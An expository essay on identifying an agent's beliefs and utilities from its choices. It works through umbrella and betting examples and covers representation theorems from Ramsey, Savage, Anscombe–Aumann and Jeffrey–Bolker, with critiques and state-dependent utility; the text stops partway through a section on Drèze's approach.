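# Identifiability of beliefs and utilities from observed behaviour

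## Beliefs, utilities and what it means to identify them

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists commonly explain an agent's choices by what it believes about the world and how much it values the possible outcomes. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a program. Observers usually see only the choices. The problem of identification is whether those choices determine the agent's beliefs and values, or whether different combinations of beliefs and values fit the same choices equally well.

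Take a woman who carries an umbrella on her walk to work. Perhaps she thinks rain likely and minds a soaking a little. Perhaps she thinks rain unlikely and dreads a soaking. Comparing the two explanations takes some vocabulary. A *state* is a way the world may turn out that she does not control, here rain or no rain. An *act* is an option that yields an outcome in each state, and an *outcome* is what she ends up with: dry and unburdened, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. Her *belief* is a probability distribution over the states. Her *utility* is a number for how good each outcome is to her. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

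EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

In the standard theory of rational choice, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The table states the two explanations in these terms. The numbers for likely rain come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which works through the same example. The other row keeps two of those utilities and changes the rest.

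| Explanation | Chance of rain | U(dry, unburdened) | U(dry, carrying) | U(wet) | EU(take) | EU(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely rain | 60% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Dread of rain | 20% | 10 | 5 | −25 | 5 | 3 |

She takes the umbrella either way. The reason is easiest to see from what the umbrella gains and costs her. If it rains, it saves her the drop from "dry, carrying" to "wet", which is 5 under likely rain and 30 under dread of rain. If it stays dry, it costs her the nuisance of carrying it, which is 5 under both. She takes the umbrella when

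(odds of rain) × (what it saves her in rain ÷ what it costs her in the dry) > 1.

The product is 1.5 under both likely rain (1.5 × 1) and dread of rain (0.25 × 6), and the choice depends only on the product.

### Changes that matter and changes that do not

Some differences between utility functions are only differences of notation. Adding 100 to every utility in a row of the table, or doubling them all, doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility, whatever the probabilities. The zero and unit of utility in this theory are conventions, like those of a temperature scale. An observer should not expect to recover the zero or the unit from a single agent's choices.

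Choices depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on the order of the outcomes. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the 60 per cent chance of rain and the order of the outcomes, but changes the utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she leaves it at home. No choice of zero and unit turns the dread-of-rain utilities into the likely-rain ones, because the relative sizes of their gaps differ.

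The two explanations predict the same choice this morning, but that difference can lead them to predict different choices tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster she trusts completely puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and she adopts that figure. If the likely-rain utilities are right, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it. If the dread-of-rain utilities are right, leaving it is worth −0.5, so she takes it.

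### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Could an observer settle the matter by watching her for longer? That depends on which explanations are in competition. Add a third, near-certain rain, with the same utilities as likely rain but a 90 per cent chance of rain. It too has her take the umbrella. To see how more mornings would tell, one needs *Bayes' rule*, which fixes how a belief should change when a sign appears:

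P(rain | sign) = P(sign | rain) × P(rain) ÷ P(sign)

In terms of odds, the rule is that the new odds of rain equal the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the sign is before rain than before a dry day. If a clear sky is three times as likely before a dry day as before rain, seeing one cuts the odds of rain to a third of their old value. If she started out nearly certain of rain, she still puts the chance at 75 per cent and takes the umbrella. If she started out thinking rain was only likely, the chance falls to 33 per cent and she leaves it. The observer can therefore tell these two explanations apart by seeing what she does on one clear morning, and had confused them only because of a lack of data.

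However many mornings we observe, we cannot tell a belief that rain is likely from a dread of rain. Each sign multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor under both explanations, provided both give the sign the same weight as evidence, so the two products stay equal. The explanations are therefore *observationally equivalent* for data of this kind, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in all of it. This is a small example of a general way to offset a change in probabilities with a change in utilities. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, made the same distinction between limits that would remain with infinitely many observations and errors that come from finite samples, as Basse and Bojinov (2020) recount in *A general theory of identification*.

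Data may determine an answer in principle but be of little practical use, because a tiny error in the data can produce a large error in the answer. *What can be estimated?* (2019) traces this gap between the identifiable and the estimable to a discontinuity in the function that maps data back to their explanation.

The trusted forecast separates a belief that rain is likely from a dread of rain, because it moves the woman's belief to a known value without changing her utilities. Economists met the same problem in markets, where each recorded price and quantity depends on both supply and demand. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with first seeing the difficulty, in 1915. An apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Shifts in one curve reveal the other as long as the other stays fixed. In the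 umbrella example, though, the observer has to assume that the woman adopted the forecaster's figure, which is itself an assumption about her beliefs.

### Identification as a question about a map

The general definition of identification has three parts: a set of candidate explanations, a rule that assigns to each the behaviour it predicts, and the feature of the explanation that the observer wants to know. Here the rule maps each pair (belief, utility) to behaviour. The feature is *identified* if it is the same in any two candidates that predict the same behaviour. The whole pair is therefore identified if the map can be inverted, up to harmless changes such as the unit of utility. Lewbel calls a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the model, would determine it uniquely.

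Econometricians call this *point identification*, because the data leave only one possible value. Often the data leave several, and the quantity is then *partially identified*. Suppose the observer knows that the likely-rain utilities are correct. She takes the umbrella on an ordinary morning, so she must believe the chance of rain on such a morning is above 50 per cent. She leaves it when the sky is clear, which implies that the chance she assigns to rain on an ordinary morning is below 75 per cent. Basse and Bojinov call the interval between these bounds the identification region, the set of values consistent with both the data and the assumptions. Observing her choices after stronger or weaker signs of the weather would narrow the interval towards 60 per cent.

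If the observer does not know the utilities, the same two choices show that the product lies between 1 and 3 but do not constrain the belief. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the choices if the disutility of getting soaked is adjusted to match. More signs would determine the product exactly but still leave the belief unconstrained. A combination of two quantities can therefore be identified even when neither quantity is, and Basse and Bojinov framed their definition so that one can assess the identifiability of each feature separately.

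Whether identification succeeds can also depend on the agent's pattern of behaviour. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) points out that an agent who is indifferent between all the options on offer could hold any beliefs. For example, if a woman never minds rain or umbrellas, an observer can't infer from her choices what weather she expects.

All of these inferences depend on her maximizing expected utility. If she carries the umbrella out of habit, the calculation still produces an interval for her belief, but the interval is not evidence of what she believes. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, even with experimental data.

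### Choices that unfold over time

Many decisions change the situation in which the next one arises. If the woman owns one umbrella and leaves it at the office on a dry evening, she has none at home the next morning. The usual model of such decisions is the Markov decision process. In each *situation* (where the umbrella is, what the sky looks like) she picks an *action*. The *transition law* p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives the utility she receives at that step. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At β = 0.9, a reward of 10 two days off counts as 8.1. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The best policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

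An agent who follows the best policy chooses in each situation the action with the highest total

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the most it can expect to collect from s′ onwards. In this setting the belief is the transition law that the agent takes to hold, which may differ from the true one. The formula bundles reward, belief and patience into one number per action, and the choice reveals only which number is largest.

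Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in econometrics and one in machine learning, that try to recover beliefs and utilities from behaviour. They write the map as π = f(β, r, p), with π for the policy, and ask whether f has an inverse. Without further restrictions it has none, as counting the unknowns suggests. With two situations and two actions, a policy consists of two free numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. β, r and p together contain nine: the discount factor, four rewards and four transition probabilities.

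The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the transition law and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust describe families of reward functions, related by reward shaping, that produce the same policy under one transition law but can produce different policies under another. An observer who chose the wrong reward function from such a family would fit behaviour under the first law perfectly but could mispredict behaviour under the second.

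### Choices seen and choices an agent would make

"Behaviour" can mean a record of what an agent did, or its policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation, including those it never enters. For example, if someone always carries an umbrella, a record of her actions does not show what she would do if a storm caught her without one. The representation theorems of decision theory require even more than a policy, namely a complete ranking of all conceivable acts, which no observer has ever had. A correct proof that preferences determine beliefs can therefore leave open whether any record of actual choices determines them.

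A person may well have a preference between a wet day with an umbrella and a dry day without one, but nobody can give her that choice, because nobody controls the weather. Baccelli calls preferences of this sort impossible choices, and he argues that fully identifying beliefs requires them.

### Two readings of the question

There is an old disagreement about what an observer finds when identifying beliefs and utilities. On one reading, they are a summary of choice. Rational agents "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, as the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* puts it, and need not compute it or have the concept. On the other reading, beliefs and utilities are facts about a mind. On this view, for example, the woman has some degree of confidence that it will rain, which her choices may or may not reveal.

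If two explanations agree about every possible choice, then on the as-if reading they are the same explanation in different notation and there is nothing further to discover, while on the psychological reading they are still rivals and at most one is true. The as-if reading solves less of the problem than it may seem to, because most equivalences hold only over a limited range of choices. A belief that rain is likely and a dread of rain summarize her choices on ordinary mornings equally well, but at least one of them is a bad summary once her choices after the trusted forecast are included.

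Baccelli mentions the direct approach of asking a person what she believes. Economists have preferred to infer beliefs from preferences, partly so that the beliefs they find are the ones on which a person is ready to act. But Baccelli also describes how this inference can mislead. A foreigner consults a local expert about an election. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, and she regards that outcome as such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her afterwards, so no one can tell from her bets what she expects. A perfect forecast of her betting would not help the foreigner, because he wants to use her belief in his own decisions.

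The as-if reading is often enough for prediction, because one can record the products of probability and utility without separating them. When rain is likely, the umbrella's products are 3 in the rainy state and 2 in the dry one, and only their sum, 5, matters for the comparison. Baccelli grants that such products are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. They fail when something changes the belief but not the utility, as the forecast did.

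Governments often need to make predictions about unprecedented conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past records show little about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust cite work by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how people would behave under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel makes most citizens better off, increases revenue and cuts emissions. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the assumptions used to identify the owners' preferences.

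Judgements of welfare depend more heavily on separating beliefs from utilities. If the umbrella fails and the woman gets soaked, fair compensation equals the nuisance of carrying an umbrella for a day if she carried it because she thought rain was likely, but six times that if she carried it because she dreads rain. Comparing her loss with a neighbour's is harder still. The choice of utility unit doesn't matter when only one person's choices are considered, but it matters when comparing two people, and neither person's choices establish that 10 of her units equal 10 of his.

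Separating beliefs from utilities matters most to someone who wants to correct a mistake. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20 per cent. If she carries the umbrella because she thinks rain is likely, her belief is false, and a friend who tells her the true figure helps her. Her expected utility is 8 if she leaves the umbrella and 5 if she takes it. If she carries it because she dreads rain, her belief is correct and taking the umbrella is sensible. In that case, a friend who talks her into leaving it at home lowers her expected utility by 2 units without correcting any mistake.

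## Theorems that derive a probability and a utility from preferences

A large enough set of preferences can separate belief from utility if the preferences obey certain rules, although one choice about an umbrella cannot. A *representation theorem* lists such rules and proves that, for any agent who obeys them, there is a probability P and a utility U such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. For identification, the important part of each theorem is its uniqueness claim, which specifies how many pairs (P, U) fit the same preferences.

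### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised the first method of this kind in "Truth and Probability" (1926). To infer the strength of a bettor's beliefs from bets, an observer must know what the stakes are worth to the bettor, but working that out from the bettor's choices between gambles requires knowing how strong those beliefs are. Ramsey avoided this circularity by finding one belief whose strength he could establish without knowing any utilities.

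Suppose the woman with the umbrella prefers a watch to a pen, and someone is about to toss a coin. She does not care in itself how the coin lands, which makes "heads" what Ramsey called an *ethically neutral* proposition. She can have the watch on heads and the pen on tails, or the pen on heads and the watch on tails. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, and p is her degree of belief in heads, then

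p U(watch) + (1 − p) U(pen) = p U(pen) + (1 − p) U(watch).

Since the two prizes differ in utility, p must be ½.

Ramsey can now use the coin to measure her utilities. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set the pen at 0 and the watch at 100. If she is indifferent between a dinner for certain and a toss for the watch or the pen, the dinner is worth 50. If she is indifferent between another prize and a toss for the watch or the dinner, that prize is worth 75. With enough different prizes, Ramsey could keep halving intervals in this way and place any prize on the scale as precisely as he liked.

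Utilities in turn measure any other belief. Offer her the watch if it rains and the pen if it doesn't. If she prefers this bet to the dinner but would rather have the prize worth 75, her degree of belief in rain lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If she is indifferent between the bet and a prize worth 60, it is 0.6. The general formula is

P(rain) = [U(sure prize) − U(pen)] ÷ [U(watch) − U(pen)],

which is a betting price with utility in place of money. Ramsey had to assume that the answer comes out the same whichever prizes one uses.

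Ramsey only sketched the theorem behind his method. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls it somewhat incomplete and proves a replacement that does not need an ethically neutral proposition. Some of Ramsey's successors define a neutral event only by the agent's indifference to swapping the prizes, while Ramsey also required that the agent not care whether the event happens. According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, both versions assume that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event occurs, which the agent's choices do not establish.

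In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price, per euro of prize, at which she would take either side of a bet on it. Suppose her price is 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells her both collects €1.10 and pays out €1 whatever the weather. She can avoid such certain losses only if her prices obey the laws of probability. But the definition assumes that every euro is worth the same to her. If she dislikes risk, she may think rain 60 per cent likely and still pay less than 60 cents for the first ticket.

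### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences alone, without a coin or money prices. His agent ranks all conceivable acts, one for each way of assigning outcomes to states. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, describes the ideal behind this set-up, in which outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters to the agent and states capture everything that influences which outcome an action brings. Even two kinds of weather and the three umbrella outcomes give nine acts. Two of these are taking the umbrella and leaving it. Another leaves the agent soaked in dry weather and dry without an umbrella in the rain.

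Savage required the ranking to be complete and transitive. His best-known further condition is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts give the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose it might also snow, which would close her office and keep her at home whether or not she had planned to take the umbrella. If her employer decides to dock her pay on snow days, both plans get worse in the same way, so her preference between them should not change. The principle makes it possible to speak of her preferences given an event, because they do not depend on what happens outside it.

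Savage then defined "more likely than" by bets. Suppose she prefers the watch to the pen. She can have the watch if it rains and the pen otherwise, or the watch if her train is late and the pen otherwise. If she prefers the first bet, she regards rain as more likely than a late train. Two more conditions keep this definition stable. The event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the prizes, as long as she prefers one prize to the other. She must also prefer the watch to the pen given any event that she does not treat as impossible.

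So far she has only an order of events, from less to more likely. To turn the order into numbers, Savage assumed that she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing an act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. This condition requires infinitely many states, although, as Dietrich notes, two outcomes can be enough. It guarantees that she can divide the states into 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of two equally likely events. Suppose, for example, that she is indifferent about which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses of the coin to bet on. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on a set of 614 sequences, but prefers betting on 615 sequences to betting on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses bring the bounds closer together. Any probability that agrees with her order must give all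 sequences of the same length the same value, so it must lie within the bounds for every number of tosses, and only one number does.

Once each event has a probability, every act amounts to a lottery over outcomes. Savage proved that the agent must be indifferent between two acts that yield the same lottery, which let him apply the utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in the 1940s. If the best of three outcomes has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of the middle one is the probability of the best at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble on the best and worst outcomes and the middle outcome for certain. Savage's theorem thus gives a single probability for each event and a utility that is unique except for its zero and unit.

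Savage's ranking contains only acts, so to say that the woman "prefers the watch to the pen", he equated each outcome with a *constant act*, which yields that outcome in every state. Constant acts define which prize is better, and so they enter the definition of "more likely than" and the condition that she prefers the better prize given any event. She can perform some constant acts, such as taking the umbrella, which leaves her dry but carrying an umbrella in any weather, but nobody can perform the act of getting soaked by rain in every state, including the dry one. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects that a reasonable agent may regard such prospects as impossible. The uniqueness of P also depends on treating a constant act as equally good in every state, a convention that Savage's conditions do not imply, as Karni (2008) shows in *A Theory of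 Bayesian Decision Making*.

### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter proof

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much shorter derivation that uses lotteries with known probabilities, such as spins of a roulette wheel. Each of their acts assigns a lottery to every state. Suppose the agent compares a bet that gives her the watch if it rains and the pen otherwise with a spin that gives her the watch with probability q and the pen otherwise. Her probability of rain is the value of q at which she is indifferent.

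The proof has two main steps. The first applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to mixtures of acts, and shows that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. The second adds the assumption that she ranks lotteries the same way in every state that matters to her. Each term must then be the same utility function multiplied by a weight that depends on the state, plus a constant that doesn't affect her ranking of acts. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are her probabilities. Two or three states are enough, because the wheel provides the fine divisions of probability that Savage needed infinitely many states to get.

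But the observer has to assume that the woman believes the wheel's stated chances. The trusted forecast example needed the same assumption, though it is easier to accept for a roulette wheel than for the weather.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: a theorem without a unique belief

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a theory that does without impossible acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its probability. For incompatible A and B,

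V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that values in this theory change with beliefs. For example, if an agent prefers A to B and learns that A is more likely than B, "A or B" becomes better news.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk that shares its title with Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) described the problem as finding every preference relation that averages, meaning that if an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" between them. A second condition, impartiality, concerns likelihood. Suppose she finds propositions A and B equally welcome, and a third, C, is better or worse than both and incompatible with each. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then adding A to C changes its value as much as adding B does, so A and B must be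 equally likely. Impartiality requires the result of this comparison to be the same for every such C.

This test compares the likelihood of equally welcome propositions only. She cannot attach the same watch to rain and to a late train in order to compare them, because "rain and a watch" is one more proposition, with whatever probability she already gives it. As a result, many pairs can fit her ranking. If P and V fit it, so do

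P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) ÷ (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V rises. Second, cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, because a probability cannot be negative. Third, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The formula for averages survives because P(A) and P(A)V(A) both add up over incompatible propositions, and therefore P′(A) and P′(A)V′(A) do too.

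Suppose a woman has applied for a job and will either get an offer or not. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and an offer has value 1 and no offer has value −1. In the table, a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1 are fixed, and c takes two different values.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ (c = ½) | V′ (c = ½) | P′ (c = −½) | V′ (c = −½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2 |
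| No offer | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 | 3/4 | −2/3 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs rank an offer above no news and no news above a rejection. But they differ even on whether an offer or a rejection is more likely.

The amount of ambiguity depends on how extreme her other prospects are. If the best and worst propositions in her ranking have values of 10 and −10, the second condition requires c to lie strictly between −0.1 and 0.1. Her probability of an offer must then lie between 45 and 55 per cent, so her belief is partially identified. If her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and P is unique. But an observer could not learn from any finite set of choices that her values have no limits, and Savage's conditions imply that they do have limits.

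Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* illustrates this freedom with a picture. Each event is an arrow whose horizontal length is P and whose height is P × V. Joining two incompatible events adds their arrows, and a steeper arrow means a better event. Rotating the whole picture, within limits, doesn't change the order of the arrows. In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. The traveller does best to go left. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees leaves that choice unchanged but gives the traveller the strange belief that Left World is 25 per cent likely if the traveller goes left and 69 per cent likely if the traveller goes right.

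One commenter objected that a traveller who thinks the world independent of the path has a further constraint on her probabilities. In this example that constraint picks out a single pair, because the path and the world stay independent only if c = 0. Demski accepted that the correlation is odd but thought it was cheating for theories like Savage's to rule it out by assumption. In the post he suggested that one might think of probability as a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each world. If so, there is no further fact about which pair is correct. But an observer who knows that the traveller considers the world independent of the path knows something about her beliefs that cannot be inferred from the ranking alone.

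Jeffrey presented his theory as a way of connecting belief and preference rather than reducing one to the other. He observed that we are often clearer about how likely someone thinks something is than about her preferences. Joyce developed this view into a theorem about an agent who ranks propositions by both preference and likelihood. Under his conditions, the two rankings together determine a unique P and a V that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If the job applicant ranks an offer and a rejection as equally likely, only the first pair in the table is consistent with both rankings.

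Joyce thinks it wrong-headed to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational desire. His theorem may well be the better account of a rational mind, but an observer who uses it needs some way to learn the agent's ranking by likelihood. Savage would have inferred the ranking from bets, which again requires constant acts. Otherwise the observer has to ask the agent or use other evidence about her beliefs, so the data are no longer only choices.

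### The same preferences under a different rule

Each of these theorems shows that an agent's preferences match those of a possible expected-utility maximizer, but not that the agent is one. Lyle Zynda showed this in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) with an alternative measure of belief, b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If the umbrella woman has a probability of 0.6 for rain, her b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. The two add up to 11, so b is not a probability. Suppose she scores each act by multiplying each utility by b − 1 and adding the results. With the likely-rain utilities, taking the umbrella scores 5 × 5.4 + 5 × 3.6 = 45 and leaving it scores 0 × 5.4 + 10 × 3.6 = 36. Every act's score is nine times its expected utility (here 5 and 4), so the new rule produces exactly the same preferences as maximizing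 expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. One can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes, an exemplary expected-utility maximizer, acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. The theorem still yields the same probability and utility, which no longer match his actual beliefs and utilities.

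One reply is that the standard pair is simpler. This has some force against Zynda's example, because multiplying by P is simpler than subtracting 1 from b and then multiplying, and an observer who only wants to summarise choices has good reason to use P. One might even say that b and P describe the same belief on two scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature, so that Zynda's agent and the standard agent may differ only in notation. Simplicity helps much less with the Jeffrey–Bolker pairs, which all use the same rule. The transformation between them can be reversed, so one could as easily start from 3/4 and 1/4 and derive the even chances. Simplicity cannot help with Holmes, where the question is about his actual state of mind.

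Another reply is that we should interpret people as rational, and that a rational person has probabilistic beliefs and maximizes expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many philosophers use representation theorems to show that rationality requires this. The reply is circular if the theorems are used for that purpose. Zynda's agent makes the same choices as the standard agent, so no bookmaker can exploit one without exploiting the other, and we can't fault the beliefs of Zynda's agent by pointing to the choices they lead to.

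An observer who only wants to measure beliefs can assume rationality without arguing in a circle, but the assumption may be false. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could keep the assumption by adding the pleasure of a bargain to their utilities. But if every impulse counts as utility, then utility is just whatever remains of preference after one factors out belief, and the claim that people maximize it becomes trivial.

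Someone who holds the as-if reading will answer that the Holmes example is incoherent, because having Moriarty's beliefs just means choosing as those beliefs would lead one to choose. Meacham and Weisberg reply that beliefs are also connected to fear, anger, perception and memory, and that it is arbitrary to define them by preference alone. Their reply seems right if the observer wants to know about a mind, since a Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs would presumably be surprised by different things, even if his choices stayed the same.

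Probabilistic belief can also be defended without mentioning choice. Joyce (1998) argues that beliefs that obey the laws of probability are closer to the truth. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that this argument does not connect the probabilities to action. An observer who accepts Joyce's argument knows what form a rational person's beliefs take but still does not know how to infer them from that person's choices.

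A modest assumption would be enough to make that connection in Savage's setting. Suppose the woman's degrees of belief are probabilities and she always prefers to bet on the event she thinks more likely. Her bets then reveal how she ranks events by likelihood, and Savage's result about order implies that only one probability fits that ranking. The observer need not assume that she calculates expected utilities. But she may break even this rule. A football supporter who would feel disloyal betting against her own team may bet on it to win although she expects it to lose, and an observer who infers her beliefs from her bets will wrongly conclude that she expects it to win.

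## When the value of an outcome depends on the state

The football supporter misleads the observer because a euro is worth less to her when her team loses than when it wins. Economists call such a utility *state-dependent*, meaning that the same outcome is worth more to the agent in some states than in others. If an observer allows for state-dependent utility, even a complete ranking of every conceivable act puts almost no limit on what the agent may believe.

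### An exchange that changes no choice

Suppose an agent ranks acts by the sum of p(s)u(x), where x is the outcome of the act in state s. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and define a new belief and a new utility:

p′(s) = p(s)k(s) ÷ K, where K = Σ p(s)k(s)

u′(s, x) = u(x) ÷ k(s)

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the new probability by the new utility cancels k(s), so p′(s)u′(s, x) = p(s)u(x) ÷ K. The exchange therefore divides every act's expected utility by K, which leaves the ranking of acts unchanged.

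Take two equally likely states, A and B, with k = (3, 1). Then K = 2 and the new belief is (3/4, 1/4), while every outcome is worth a third as much as before in A and the same in B. An act originally worth 60 in A and 20 in B had an expected utility of 40 and now has 20. An act originally worth 30 in A and 40 in B had 35 and now has 17.5. Both expected utilities are halved, so the agent still prefers the first act.

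Setting k(s) = p′(s) ÷ p(s) can produce any belief p′ that gives every state some chance. The two explanations of the umbrella differ by this kind of exchange. Even an observer who knows how the agent ranks every act, including the impossible ones, therefore cannot determine which belief the agent holds.

Savage's conditions can't distinguish the two pairs, because they concern only preferences, and both pairs produce the same ones. The conditions guarantee that some state-independent utility fits the agent's ranking, but not that this utility is the agent's own. Tsakas thinks that economists came to treat Savage's probability as the agent's actual belief partly because they confused these two claims (*Belief identification by proxy*, 2025).

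### Mr Smith's bets

Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter, using the example of a Mr Smith whose wife must undergo an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer wants to learn from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. Baccelli considers several ways the wife's death might change Mr Smith.

Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but √x if she dies, because he would be more cautious as a widower. He can bet either on failure or on an event he gives a 10 per cent chance, say that she survives and comes home within the week. With $100 at stake, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which has an expected utility of 10, against 5 for failure. With $9 at stake, he prefers to bet on failure, by 1.5 to 0.9. Savage's conditions forbid such a reversal, so an observer who checks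 them will notice the violation.

If Mr Smith would merely be downhearted after a failure and enjoy each dollar half as much, the observer will not notice, because his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Savage's method then assigns success a probability of 2/3, although he believes it is 1/2. Paying him for an accurate forecast does not help either. The usual payment scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the error, so someone who cares only about the expected amount of money does best to report honestly. Tsakas shows that this no longer holds when the value of money depends on the state. Mr Smith, for example, does best to report 2/3.

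### Dollars and yen

An observer who prefers a state-independent utility because it is simpler may still have more than one to choose from. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example that used two currencies.

Suppose a dollar is worth 100 yen in state A and 200 yen in state B, and the agent's utility is linear in money. She is indifferent between receiving one dollar if A occurs and receiving one dollar if B occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her probability of A is 1/2. But the same prizes are worth 100 yen in A and 200 yen in B, so if a yen is instead worth the same to her in both states, then p(A) × 100 = p(B) × 200, and her probability of A is 2/3.

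Both descriptions use a constant utility for money and predict the same choices. Baccelli, who retells the argument, observes that the probability varies with the unit of account, which is chosen by convention. The observer can't tell which currency really gives her the same satisfaction in A as in B without knowing how her utilities compare across states.

Karni calls the convention behind Savage's unique probability "devoid of behavioral content". Even if the agent has a definite belief and obeys all of Savage's conditions, no choice between acts could refute the claim that Savage's number measures that belief. Relying on the convention can harm an insurer. If he attributes the wrong prior and utility to a client, he may mispredict how she will respond to news and offer her a new policy that she accepts but that gives her no reason to take the care he was counting on.

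Savage answered Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has recovered" count as different outcomes. His theory then requires Mr Smith to rank an act that yields "$50 and she has recovered" even in the state where she dies. Savage admitted the problem was serious and said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

### Changing the agent's beliefs

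Several later proposals keep the agent's utilities fixed and vary her beliefs, as the trusted forecast did for the woman with the umbrella. Around 1960, the economist Jacques Drèze began with agents who can influence the state. For example, an archer who will win $100 if he misses the target can miss on purpose. This influence usually makes it harder for an observer to judge how good a shot he is, but Drèze made use of it.

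To see how influence helps, suppose the agent's belief about A and B is (1/2, 1/2) if she does nothing and (1/4, 3/4) if she takes a precaution. The exchange with k = (3, 1) divides the expected utility of every act without the precaution by 2, but divides that of every act with the precaution by only 1.5. It therefore changes how acts with the precaution compare with acts without it, and her choices can expose it. An exchange escapes detection only if K is the same under both beliefs:

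½k(A) + ½k(B) = ¼k(A) + ¾k(B).

This holds only if k(A) = k(B), in which case the exchange alters neither the belief nor the relative utilities.

In Drèze's model, the observer does not need to see how the agent influences the state, because her influence is revealed by a preference for learning relevant information before she acts. For example, if a coin toss decides whether an archer is paid for hitting the target or for missing it, he prefers to see the result before he shoots, so he knows whether to aim at the target.

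With more states, the agent needs more kinds of influence: as many linearly independent probability vectors as there are states. In one of Baccelli's examples an agent can choose among three beliefs about three states:

| | Belief 1 | Belief 2 | Belief 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) | (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) |
| Alternative that fits the same choices | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |

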